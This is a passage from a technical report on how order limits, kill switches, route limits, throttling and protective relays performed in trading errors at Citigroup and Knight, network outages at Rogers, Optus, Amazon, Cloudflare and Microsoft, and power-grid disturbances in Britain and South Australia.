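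A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to offset a client's trade. Traders could build a basket with a separate spreadsheet tool or directly in the order system. The spreadsheet tool was unavailable that morning, so the trader used the order system and typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for value. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

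The trader checked the total, but in a field that depended on an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up window listed 711 warnings: 65 hard blocks and the rest soft. Only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. One soft block should have shown that the whole basket exceeded $100 million, but without the data feed it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader overrode the soft warnings without reading them all. A final window then showed a remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

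The orders went to an algorithm that spreads a sale over the day in line with a share's usual trading volume. The FCA's figures show what happened to them:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them before they left the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
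| They remained free to trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

By the time the trader cancelled the basket, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

#### What each limit contributed

The hard blocks stopped 56% of the basket by value before any order reached an exchange, and the soft blocks stopped none of it. The last warning window showed an accurate total of $196 billion and still made no difference, so better wording alone might not have made the earlier warnings work. The system's rejection of another $7 billion in orders was partly luck, because it happened when data was missing and some markets were closed for a holiday.

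The main hard block had a limit of $2 billion per order. Orders in the faulty basket averaged about $1.3 billion, so most of them passed. Orders in the intended basket would have averaged about $166,000, so the limit was about 12,000 times the normal size and could catch only the very largest mistakes.

The system also cancelled only the orders that broke a limit and let the rest continue, even though 58 oversized orders in one basket were strong evidence that something was wrong with all 349. A rule that held the whole basket whenever one order hit a hard block would have prevented the incident, but it would also have delayed otherwise good baskets that contained one bad order.

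Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had no such block. London's hard block on orders larger than 95% of a share's average daily trading applied only to orders that bypassed the algorithms. The FCA concluded that either block would have cancelled the entire basket.

Judging by the alerts it generated, a cap on the message rate seems to have limited the sale more than the other controls that acted during it. The algorithm's slow schedule also limited the sale, although its purpose was to get a good price and not to contain errors. After 14 minutes, the algorithm had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received.

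Within two weeks, Citigroup had given London a $4 billion hard block on baskets and cut the limit for each order to $250 million. It also extended the 95% block to orders that go through the algorithms. The basket limit is still loose by itself. A mistake that made a $58 million basket 60 times too large would create a basket of about $3.5 billion, more than twice what Citigroup sold by accident. That is under the $4 billion limit, so the other two blocks would have to stop it.

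### Limits that had changed or stopped working

One of the controls that acted in May 2022 suspended trading in a share once its price had moved too far from where the order began. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. At 15%, the control suspended eight orders worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have caught more. Even at 5%, the control would have acted only after a share had fallen by more than the whole index did.

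The PRA also found that traders elsewhere in the firm had changed one system's maximum trade size about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval. Only 31 of the changes were increases, so most probably did no harm, but a limit that traders can change themselves is close to a soft block. Internal reviewers had also warned in 2020 that managers of some London desks were not monitoring how often traders overrode soft blocks.

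A limit can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. In January 2021, Citigroup's engineers switched off a check in its order router because another system already performed it. A software bug then disabled three more controls, including the one that detects duplicate orders. In May 2021, the router began sending orders for one company's shares at about 600 a second.

Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because the bug had disabled the control that sent it. The exchange noticed the loop at 2:27 p.m. Citigroup's engineers had obtained approval and cancelled the parent order by hand by 2:45 p.m., when the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders. At 600 a second, that takes about 30 minutes, so the loop had probably been running for 12 minutes before the exchange noticed it.

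An exchange's own limits offer some protection because they do not run on the firm's software. RTS 7, as reproduced in the FCA handbook, requires trading venues to cap the number of orders each member sends per second and to be able to suspend a member and cancel its orders.

### How long people took to act

| | Knight, 2012 | Citigroup, 2021 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First automatic warning | About 89 minutes before the market opened | None from the disabled control | Before any order reached an exchange |
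| Who noticed the trouble | Senior staff, as the market opened | The exchange, after about 12 minutes | The trader, after about 10 minutes |
| Time from noticing to stopping | About 45 minutes | 18 minutes | 3½ minutes |

Knight's staff noticed their problem sooner than the Citigroup trader did but took longer to stop it, because they could see the positions but had to search for the source. The Citigroup trader opened a risk screen at 9:07 a.m., saw a large and growing negative position instead of the expected positive one, and went back to the order system. There was only one basket to cancel, although it took several attempts. RTS 6 makes a narrow stop like this possible by requiring firms to be able to identify the program and the trader behind every order. A firm that can't do this must either stop everything or search for the source.

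Short delays were expensive in both cases. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute. Citigroup sold about $100 million a minute, so the 3½ minutes of cancelling may account for about $350 million of the sales.

Faster alerts would not have helped Citigroup much. Its trading system produced 284 alerts in six seconds, one for each oversized order. The team that normally watched them was on leave, and the desk covering for it was phoning colleagues and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team's software filtered out most of the alerts. That team sent an email at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later.

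### Why successes are hard to find

Firms and regulators seldom publish cases in which an order limit or kill switch worked. Regulators publish their findings when they fine a firm, and firms have little reason to disclose a mistake that their controls caught. We know that Citigroup's hard blocks stopped a trader from selling $248 billion of shares by mistake only because the firm's other controls failed. The published cases are therefore useful for understanding how limits fail, but not for estimating how often they do.

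Firms may already have the data for a better estimate, because ESMA expects them to count how often each limit acts and to use the figures when they review the settings. A count alone would mix errors with large orders that traders intended to send. If a limit blocked 1,000 orders in a year, the firm would also need to know how many of those orders traders later resubmitted with approval. The resubmitted orders would mostly be unnecessary blocks, and the number of other blocked orders would be a rough maximum for the mistakes the limit stopped.

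## Reports on network outages: limits absent, triggered together or faulty

Large network companies often publish accounts of their own outages, and governments investigate when millions of people lose phone service. Two national outages, at Rogers in Canada and Optus in Australia, began in much the same way, when far too much routing information reached the phone company's routers. Rogers's central routers had no limit on how much they would accept, and they crashed. About 90 Optus routers had such a limit, and they all disconnected themselves.

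### Rogers: no limit on the core routers

The fullest account of the Canadian outage is *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which the consulting firm Xona Partners wrote for the telecoms regulator. Rogers carried its mobile, home and business traffic over one set of central routers, called the core. On 8 July 2022, the company was in the sixth of seven phases of upgrading it.

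Rogers's routers used BGP for routes across the whole internet and OSPF for the much smaller set of routes inside the company. The distribution routers, which link customers' local networks to the core, used both, and a filter controlled which BGP routes they copied into OSPF. At 4:43 a.m., staff deleted that filter while tidying up the configuration. The distribution routers then copied the full BGP table into OSPF, which passes routes from router to router. The core routers ran out of memory and processing power and began to fail within two minutes.

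More than 12 million customers lost service, including Interac, which handles electronic payments across Canada. Rogers finished restoring service at about 7:00 the next morning.

Rogers had set no limit on the number of BGP routes that a distribution router could copy into OSPF, or on the number that a core router would accept. Either limit could have helped. The company's standard configuration also let every BGP route through unless a filter stopped it, so deleting the filter removed the only protection.

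Rogers had initially rated the upgrade as high risk. After the early phases went well, its risk-scoring software rated the sixth phase low risk, so the change needed no laboratory test or senior approval. But the earlier phases had involved different changes, so their success was little evidence that deleting this filter was safe.

### Optus: the same limit on 90 routers

On 8 November 2023, Optus's parent company, Singtel, was upgrading software at an exchange it runs, where networks pass traffic and routing information to each other. During the upgrade, Optus received its routing information through a different Singtel router from usual. *The Optus network outage*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee's report, reports that at about 4:05 a.m. an unexpectedly large number of routes spread through Optus's network and exceeded a preset limit on about 90 routers. Each router disconnected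 itself from the core to avoid overload. About 10.2 million subscribers lost service, and the outage affected an estimated 400,000 small businesses, many of which could not take card payments.

iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings* quotes Optus's explanation that the limits were defaults from the manufacturer, Cisco. The chief executive told the Senate committee that her team had not known about them. Cisco replied that the routers had performed as configured. Both statements can be true, since an operator who never changes a default has still accepted it.

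According to Parliament of Australia's *Risk and resiliency*, Optus finished a major review of its network design in October 2023 and regularly ran 42 tests of its backup arrangements. None of this work identified the risk that all the routers would disconnect together. iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8* adds that the company had rehearsed an outage across all of Western Australia but not across the whole country. Its backup arrangements also depended on the routers that disconnected. The 90 routers were a single failure domain because they shared a threshold of the kind described in the theory section.

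| | Rogers, 2022 | Optus, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on incoming routes | None on the core routers | Maker's default on about 90 routers |
| What the routers did | Crashed | Disconnected themselves |
| Time to find the cause or a fix | About 14 hours | About 6 hours |
| Length of the outage | About 26 hours | About 12 hours |

Optus's limit may have shortened the outage, because the routers recorded alerts when they passed the threshold and those alerts led engineers to the fix. The engineers still took six hours to find it, pursuing six theories and reversing some of their own overnight work without effect. The two networks also differed in other ways, so the limit may not be why Optus recovered sooner.

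### Where to put a route limit and what it should do

Engineers call this kind of limit a *maximum-prefix* limit, because a prefix is the block of addresses that a route leads to. According to Cisco's guide to the feature, the router counts the routes it receives from each neighbouring router and, by default, logs a warning at 75% of the maximum. Above the maximum, it closes the connection and drops every route it learned from that neighbour. In the guide's demonstration, the maximum is 10, and the router loses all the routes when an eleventh arrives. The connection then stays down until an engineer resets it.

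An operator can choose a different response:

- **Warn only.** The router keeps accepting routes. This would have done nothing for Rogers, whose core began to fail within two minutes.
- **Disconnect and retry.** The router reconnects after a set time. Siddiqui, in *Optus Outage Exposes Australia's Internet Resilience*, points out that it will disconnect again if the flood has not stopped.
- **Discard the excess.** The router keeps the connection and ignores routes above the maximum. STIG Viewer (2024), which reproduces a US security guide for Cisco routers, uses this setting in its example.

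Discarding the excess does the least damage if most of the extra routes are unwanted. Otherwise, customers lose access to whichever destinations the router left out, though that is still a much smaller loss than Optus suffered. An automatic retry might also have restored Optus within minutes if the flood of routes had passed by then.

Where a limit is set matters as much as what the router does when it is reached. Suppose the routers at a company's border accept up to 1.5 million routes and the routers inside accept 1 million. If a faulty neighbour sends 1.2 million, the border routers let them all in, and every inner router that receives them disconnects. If the settings were swapped, the border router would disconnect only the faulty neighbour and the rest of the network would keep running. Madory, working from measurements taken outside the network, suggests in *Digging into the Optus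 Outage* that Optus may have had looser limits at its border than inside. Optus later reconfigured its gateway routers to stop large routing changes from spreading inwards, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*.

Xona Partners conclude that an overload limit on the core routers could have prevented the Rogers outage. But the Optus case suggests that if every core router had reacted to the flood by disconnecting, Rogers would still have had an outage much like Optus's. A cap on the distribution routers would have been safer because it would have stopped the flood before it reached the core.

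The US guide recommends a maximum slightly above the number of routes expected from each neighbour. That number grows with the internet, so a fixed limit becomes tighter every year, much as the 1988 halt thresholds did when the Dow rose. In c-nsp's *BGP maximum-prefix on ASR9000s* (2020), a discussion on a mailing list for network engineers, one engineer had just seen a warning at 786,433 routes on a router with a default maximum of 1,048,576. Another replied that the default had been a known issue for a decade or more. For connections that did not need a limit, his team's standard setting was 4,294,967,295, which in practice is no limit. Optus may not have used that router model, but the exchange shows how an overly tight default can lead engineers to remove the protection completely, which would leave them as exposed as Rogers was.

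### Why emergency calls failed

A mobile phone that cannot find its own company's network can make an emergency call over a competitor's, but in both outages many phones did not attempt this. Rogers's radio masts kept transmitting after the network core had failed, so phones stayed connected to masts that could not complete a call. Some people got through on older 2G and 3G equipment when the core briefly came back, and some newer phones switched networks automatically. Rogers did not tell the companies that run the 9-1-1 network about the failure until almost four hours after it began.

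As a safeguard, Optus's 4G and 5G masts automatically stopped transmitting when they lost their connection to the core network, but some 3G equipment stayed on. A government review concluded that the live 3G masts probably kept some phones from looking for another network. This failure to trip came during an outage that the routers' limits had caused by tripping together.

Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, found that 2,145 people could not reach the emergency service during an Optus outage, and that Optus failed to check afterwards on 369 people who had tried to call. ACMA also concluded that the outage should have been preventable (*Optus pays $12 million penalty for Triple Zero outage*, 2024).

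### Operators locked out of their own networks

Both companies struggled to reach the equipment they had to repair. The network that Rogers's engineers used to manage routers ran over the core, and so did most of their phones. Rogers had to send other carriers' SIM cards to its sites so that staff could talk to each other, and send engineers to the routers in person. Staff could not read the error logs at first, and because they had made several changes that night, they did not know which one to reverse. At Optus, about 100 devices in 14 places had to restart before service could return, and staff had to visit the sites because they could not restart the routers remotely.

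Facebook had a similar problem on 4 October 2021. Facebook (2021) explains that, during routine maintenance, engineers issued a command to measure the spare capacity of the network that joins its data centres. The command instead disconnected every data centre. A program that audits such commands should have blocked it, but a bug let it through.

The audit program was a gate like those in the simulation section, but it was faulty. Ordinary commands can't reveal such a fault, because working and broken gates both let harmless commands through. To detect it, an operator has to send the gate a dangerous command in a test network and check whether the gate blocks it.

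Engineers then had to go to the data centres. PBS's *Facebook blames massive outage on error during routine maintenance* reports that physical security slowed them down, because Facebook had designed its routers to be hard to modify even in person. As in Google's 2019 outage, losing the network made the repair harder. Xona Partners recommend a separate management network, with a backup connection from another company. Such a connection also lets an operator use a kill switch when the main network is down.

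### Amazon: a check that went out of date

Amazon's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 started with a check whose result was correct at the time but later went out of date. AWS traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. Computers look up DynamoDB's network address through DNS. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing which load balancers should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run in separate locations so that the others can continue if one fails.

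Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It makes this check only once. The failure then took four steps:

1. One Enactor checked its plan, began to apply it and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the newer plan with its old one.
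4. The second Enactor ran a clean-up that deletes very old plans, and it deleted the one now in use.

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, DynamoDB's main address no longer pointed to any server. The deletion also left the records in a state no Enactor could repair. Engineers identified the problem by 12:38 a.m. and had restored the records by 2:25.

Belter and Głąbowski argue for checking the assumptions behind an approval until the action is complete, and this case supports them. If the slow Enactor had repeated its check just before each change, it would have rejected the old plan. Two simple limits would also have helped, one against deleting the plan in use and one against publishing an empty list of addresses. Running three independent Enactors protected Amazon against losing one, but it also allowed two to conflict.

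#### Throttling as a way to recover

The outage continued after DynamoDB was repaired. A separate system manages the physical servers that provide customers' rented computing capacity, and it must keep renewing a *lease* on each server. The leases had been expiring since DynamoDB failed. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew them all, but the work took so long that many attempts timed out and went back into the queue. This was a metastable failure, because the overload continued after its cause had gone.

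Suppose 1,000 servers request a lease at once, the system handles 10 requests a second, and a request expires after 60 seconds. The first 600 succeed. The other 400 expire before their turn, and if the system still processes them, new requests have to wait behind them. If engineers admit only 500 requests at a time, each waits at most 50 seconds and both groups of 500 succeed.

Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., after trying other remedies, they limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the system's machines to clear their queues. By 5:28 the system had leases on all the servers. Because of the limit, customers who tried to start new servers often received an error message that they had exceeded the request limit. Engineers began relaxing the limits at 11:23, and the service was back to normal at 1:50 p.m., 14 hours after the start of a database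 failure that lasted less than three hours.

Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on demand, was short of capacity, so engineers also held back background jobs to leave room for requests that someone was waiting on.

#### Health checks that removed healthy capacity

Because of a backlog in another system, new servers came into use before their network settings reached them. Health checks on these servers failed and then passed, so Amazon's load balancers repeatedly removed equipment and put it back. The extra work slowed the health-check system, and the delays set off automatic failover, which takes a whole location out of use and sends its traffic elsewhere. Applications that needed the lost capacity began to refuse connections.

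The trouble started at 5:30 a.m., and Amazon's monitoring detected it at 6:52. At 9:36, 2 hours and 44 minutes after detection, engineers used the kill switch to turn off automatic failover, which brought the healthy equipment back and ended the connection errors. AWS gives no reason for the delay. Engineers may have needed time to be sure that the equipment was healthy, because with failover off, a location that really had failed would have stayed in use. They switched failover back on at 2:09 p.m.

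Amazon has promised a "velocity control" that limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. For example, a load balancer might have 30 machines spread evenly over three locations and need 18 to carry its traffic. If health checks wrongly failed in two locations, failover without a cap would leave only 10. A cap of 10 removals would leave 20, which is enough. If both locations really had failed, the cap would keep 10 broken machines in use, and about half of the requests would go to them.

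The cap applies to each load balancer separately, like Smith and Pai's budget for each router, so a fault in the shared health-check system could still make thousands of load balancers remove capacity at once. This is less serious than it is for routers, because each application would keep most of its capacity.

Amazon also plans to throttle incoming work automatically, based on the length of the queue. After the outage, it switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. AWS describes that automation as crucial for adding capacity and handling broken hardware, so this kill switch hampers both for as long as the automation stays off.

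### Cloudflare: a cap that crashed the software

Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, and filters out attacks and unwanted automated traffic. On 18 November 2025, a cap in its filtering software caused an outage. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince (2025), calls it the company's worst since 2019.

One part of Cloudflare's software estimates whether a request comes from a person or a bot, using a file of *features*, the traits of a request that a machine-learning model uses. Cloudflare sends out a new version of the file every few minutes because bots change quickly. The software reserved memory for 200 features and normally used about 60. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates, which pushed it over the 200-feature limit. The newer version of the software had no instructions for handling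 this, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages.

The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marks it as a bot, so websites that blocked bots turned away real people. Neither version took the obvious safe step of rejecting the new file and continuing to use the previous one. The cap was reasonable, at more than three times the normal number of features, but the software mishandled files that exceeded it.

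At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so the file the system produced every five minutes could be good or bad. The network recovered and failed again, and engineers suspected an attack. They traced the trouble to the file by 13:37 UTC, about two hours after the first errors. At 14:24 they stopped producing new versions of the file, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing normally.

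Prince listed "more global kill switches for features" among the repairs. A switch for the bot filter could have restored traffic, though it would also have let bots through. But engineers would first have had to know which feature to switch off, so it would probably have saved them less than an hour.

### Cloudflare: a kill switch that caused an outage

Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, a kill switch took down part of the network. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers were protecting customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They were gradually rolling out a change that made the software inspect more of each request. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned it off with a kill switch for misbehaving rules.

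Engineers had used the switch successfully several times, but never on a rule of the "execute" type, which runs a second set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, so the second set produced no results. Later code tried to read those results anyway and failed, because of an error that had been in the code for years.

The switch took effect across the network within seconds. Websites that used both Cloudflare's older software and its standard set of protective rules returned errors for nearly every request. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves. Automatic alerts arrived within three minutes, and engineers had reversed the change everywhere after 25 minutes.

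Turning off the testing tool should have been safe because Cloudflare's customers did not need it, but the software had a fault in how it ran without the tool. A switch therefore needs testing on every kind of thing it can turn off.

A kill switch has to act fast in an emergency, which makes it hard to apply gradually. But turning off the testing tool was not as urgent as stopping an attack. Cloudflare could have turned it off in a few places first and kept the instant method for cases where delay does more harm than a mistake.

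### The repairs and the outage they led to

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) announced a repair programme called "Fail Small" two weeks after the second outage. It found that both outages had followed an instant worldwide change to settings, whereas Cloudflare already released new software in stages. Cloudflare reported in 2026 that it had completed the programme, which made several changes:

- **Gradual changes.** A system called Snapstone introduces new settings in stages, watches the network's health and automatically reverses a change that does harm.
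- **Safer responses to bad data.** Software keeps the last good settings where it can, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale" and which is a form of failing static. If it has none, it either lets traffic through unfiltered or blocks it, depending on which is less harmful.
- **Smaller failure domains.** Separate copies of some services handle different groups of customers, and customers on free plans receive changes first.
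- **Emergency access.** Engineers have backup ways into 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April 2026.

These changes address the faults directly. Cloudflare says that a bad feature file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. It does not say how many harmful changes the new system has caught, or how much the stages delay urgent protection against attacks. Sending changes to free customers first means that they bear the harm from mistakes, without making mistakes less likely.

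One task in the programme caused another outage on 20 February 2026. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to other networks through BGP. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026), by a writer on software reliability, says engineers were automating the removal of addresses that customers no longer wanted on Cloudflare. According to VPNCentral's *Cloudflare Faces 6-Hour Global Outage from BYOIP Config Error*, the new software left a filter blank in its request, and the system queued every matching address block for deletion. The outage affected about a quarter of the service's users.

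*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that the outage began at 17:48 UTC and that engineers stopped the program about an hour later. If customers normally remove 20 address blocks a day, a cap of 50 would have stopped the program sooner, with nearly everyone still online. Cloudflare has since promised to limit such deletions.

Some customers could restore their addresses from Cloudflare's control panel. But Laravel, which hosts web applications, found the option locked and had to wait for Cloudflare, so its service was down for about three and a quarter hours (Laravel, 2026).

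### Microsoft: barriers that did not hold

Staged releases do not catch every fault. Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 came from a software change that had gone through a staged release in July and run without trouble for more than three months. The fault appeared only under certain kinds of heavy load, and Microsoft's load tests missed it because they ran on weaker machines, where it did not appear. This account comes from the company's preliminary report, as summarised in Head Topics' *Microsoft November 12 Outage Caused by July Code Change and Failover Cascade*.

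These servers pass users' connections on to email and other services. Nearly 14% of them were already out of action, so each of the others had about 16% more work. Automated systems then moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, onto the same servers. At the busiest time of the American day, some servers stopped responding. The traffic controller sent their users to healthy servers, which failed in turn, as in the ten-server example. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

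Microsoft divides these servers into thousands of units, with barriers between groups meant to stop a failure in one from spreading. The barriers failed, and the preliminary report does not explain why. Restarted servers failed again under the waiting traffic, and the outage lasted almost 24 hours. A capacity budget like Google's might have blocked the transfer of Teams traffic while 14% of the servers were missing. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft now plans smaller failure domains, separate shares of capacity and a different way of redistributing traffic.

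### How far to trust incident reports

First accounts of an outage can be wrong. Optus initially pointed to changes from an outside network and only later to its own routers' default settings. It told the Senate that 229 emergency calls had failed, then raised the figure to at least 2,697 because the first search of the records had used the wrong setting. Prince writes that Cloudflare's feature file doubled in size, which would mean about 120 features, but also that it contained more than 200. His timeline shows the main failure lasting about three hours, but the company's later plan gives two hours and ten minutes.

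Companies usually write these reports themselves and choose what to include. Outside investigators can ask harder questions, but they also depend on the company's records. Xona Partners worked mainly from information that Rogers supplied, and the published version of its report has much of the technical detail blacked out, including part of the explanation of how the flood began.

A good outage report can establish the order of events, which limits existed and what each one did. That is enough to show that a limit can fail in a particular way, but it is much weaker evidence of what would have happened with a different limit. Xona Partners write that an overload limit could have prevented the Rogers outage, and Cloudflare writes that its repairs would have prevented two of its own outages. Both claims are informed judgements about something nobody observed. An operator could test such a claim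 by recreating the fault on a copy of the network.

The cases in this section also cannot show how often limits fail, because each was chosen for the part that a limit or its absence played. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a tracker that counted 18 major outages at four large cloud companies between January and 10 November 2026. Of the three it lists for Microsoft's Azure service, two came from problems with power or cooling. Successes are as hard to find as in trading, because few people outside a company hear when a border router drops one faulty neighbour.

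## Reports and statistics from power grids: protective settings and load shedding

Like Optus's routers, most equipment on a power grid is set to disconnect to prevent damage to itself. A generator or line that stays connected through a serious fault can be expensively damaged, but disconnecting it shifts its load to other equipment. Whoever chooses the setting has to weigh harm to one machine against the risk of spreading the failure.

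### Layers of automatic action

A *relay* measures current, voltage or frequency and opens a circuit breaker when the measurement crosses a set value. When lightning or a fallen tower causes a short circuit, relays usually disconnect the line in about a tenth of a second. Until they do, the voltage dips across the surrounding region. Engineers coordinate relays so that those nearest the fault act first and others act only if the fault continues.

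Many lines also have *automatic reclosing*, which reconnects the line after a pause, because a fault caused by lightning usually disappears once the current stops. If the fault is still there, reconnecting the line causes another voltage dip for everyone nearby.

Generators need settings that keep them connected through voltage dips, an ability engineers call *ride-through*. *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), a report by AEMO, the company that operates the grid in eastern and southern Australia, gives the limits of one wind turbine. The turbine can stay connected for 300 milliseconds when the voltage falls to 5% of normal, and disconnects if the dip is deeper or lasts longer.

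*Load shedding* keeps electricity demand in balance with supply. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal value, which is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and Australia and 60 Hz in North America. If the frequency falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. To prevent this, relays cut off groups of customers in stages. In South Australia in 2016, the stages began at 49 Hz and ended at 47.5 Hz. People decide in advance which groups lose power first, because nobody could make that choice in a fraction of a second.

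A *remedial action scheme* is a prepared response to a particular failure. Operators arm it when conditions call for it. Suppose two lines carry 500 MW each from a power station to a city, and each can carry 700 MW. If one trips, the other has to carry 1,000 MW. The operator can limit the station to 700 MW at all times, or arm a scheme that cuts 300 MW of generation as soon as either line trips. The scheme allows more power while both lines are working, but if one trips and the scheme fails to act, the other overloads.

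The reliability of such a scheme is hard to measure because the scheme seldom acts. A scheme that failed a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of working ten times in a row. Pooling records from many schemes gives a larger sample, but their designs vary so much that an average may not apply to any one of them.

The French grid company RTE, which ran the power-network competitions, also uses *zone controllers* on its real grid. Each one manages a small area where wind and solar farms sometimes produce more than the local lines can carry. It relieves overloads by switching equipment, charging a battery or reducing the farms' output. People set the line limits and decide which actions the controller may take.

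For example, a line might be able to carry 100 MW indefinitely and 120 MW for ten minutes. If another line fails and the flow rises to 112 MW, the controller has ten minutes to charge a battery at 8 MW and cut 4 MW of wind power. Without a controller that can act in time, operators would have to reduce wind power beforehand in case the other line failed. If the controller does nothing, a relay still protects the line by tripping it, but that would shift all 112 MW to neighbouring lines.

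### How often protection misoperates

Relays act so often that grid companies can calculate an error rate, which is rarely possible for the limits in network management or trading. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, tracks it by region. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) gives the definition:

**Misoperation rate = misoperations ÷ all protection system operations**

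In the last three months of 2025, WECC, the reliability body for western North America, counted 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations, a rate of 4.3%. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports a rate of nearly 6% for 2024 in MRO, another region. That was MRO's lowest rate in six years.

A 4.3% misoperation rate matters more when several relays have to act in one disturbance. If each of ten operations has an independent 4.3% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is 36%. Relays that share a wrong setting may also fail together.

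Misoperations are much more common in serious events. According to RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs*, they played a part in 34 of the 60 transmission-related events that NERC reported for 2024, and in 46 of 70 the year before. They did not necessarily cause all of those events, and their share is bound to be large because a fault that relays clear correctly seldom becomes serious enough to report.

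Unnecessary trips are by far the largest category, as the first section noted. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found in NERC's data that incorrect settings are their leading cause on power lines, so replacing old relays will not be enough if engineers copy the wrong settings into the new ones.

The overall misoperation rate counts false trips and failures to trip equally, although a failure to trip can do more damage. A false trip disconnects one healthy line, but when a relay fails to trip a faulty line, relays farther away have to disconnect that line and possibly several healthy ones. A region could therefore lower its misoperation rate by making relays less sensitive and still become more vulnerable to cascades.

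The rate also leaves out settings that work as intended but spread a failure. The wind farms and data centres in the cases below mostly operated as their owners had set them to.

### Great Britain, 2019: load shedding that worked

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Within seconds, an offshore wind farm lost most of its output and part of a gas-fired power station shut down. Hundreds of megawatts of small generators also disconnected. Many had relays with the same threshold, which treated a rapid change in frequency as a sign that the local network had separated from the main grid. The network had not separated, so these trips were unnecessary.

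The grid's reserves briefly stopped the fall in frequency, but then another part of the power station shut down. A little over a minute after the lightning strike, the frequency reached 48.8 Hz and set off the first stage of load shedding, which cut off about 1.1 million customers. The frequency was back to normal within about five minutes, and the customers had power again within about 45 minutes.

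Load shedding stopped the cascade with a known loss of supply to customers, but the order in which circuits were disconnected was flawed. One of the circuits that lost power supplied Newcastle Airport. An operator who sets the order years in advance has to keep checking which customers each circuit serves.

Some trains around London shut down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, even though they still had power. Drivers could restart some of them, but others stayed locked out until a technician reached each one. Passengers waited for hours, although the frequency had recovered within minutes. As with Optus's routers, the need for a manual reset made a brief disturbance much more disruptive.

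Britain has since made the relays on small generators less sensitive. The old setting could disconnect a generator when the frequency changed by 0.125 Hz a second, while the new one tolerates 1 Hz a second. However, a generator may now take longer to detect a real separation from the grid, which can endanger people repairing the local network.

### South Australia, 2016: a budget for voltage dips

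On 28 September 2016, tornadoes damaged three transmission lines in South Australia. AEMO's report describes how this led to a blackout for about 850,000 customers. Relays cleared every fault correctly, and the wind turbines could ride through each voltage dip on its own. But many wind farms had a limit on how many dips their turbines would ride through in two minutes.

AEMO did not know about these budgets. The table gives the settings and what happened to each group of wind farms.

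| Wind farms | Dips allowed in two minutes | Result | Setting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five farms, including Hallett and North Brown Hill | 2 | Lost about 198 MW, starting at the third dip | 6, or 15 to 19 |
| Hornsdale and two at Snowtown | 5 | Lost about 194 MW at the sixth dip | 20 |
| Waterloo | 10 | Stayed connected through six dips | Unchanged |

Only dips deep enough to activate a turbine's ride-through mode counted towards its budget. A ninth farm, Mt Millar, had no such budget, but its turbines stopped sending power during a dip and were slow to resume. The farm accounted for most of the remaining loss.

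Together, the nine farms lost 456 MW in less than seven seconds. About 35 MW of this came from turbines that shut down because of high wind. AEMO found in simulations that the grid would have survived even a 200 MW loss from high wind if the farms had ridden through all the dips.

The failure then spread in three steps:

1. The main connection to the neighbouring state of Victoria made up for the lost wind power, and the flow on it rose to about 890 MW.
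2. About 0.7 seconds after the last wind farm's loss, a relay detected that the two states' generators were falling out of step and opened the connection.
3. South Australia was left about 1,000 MW short, with total demand of 1,826 MW, and its frequency collapsed.

AEMO had been running the grid so that this connection would remain stable if the state suddenly lost 260 MW. That margin was enough to cover the loss of the first group of farms, but not the loss of both. The relay on the connection worked as designed, and AEMO judged its action appropriate, because generators that stay connected while out of step can suffer damage and disturb the rest of the grid.

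#### Why load shedding came too late

The speed at which frequency falls depends on the shortage and on the energy stored in spinning generators:

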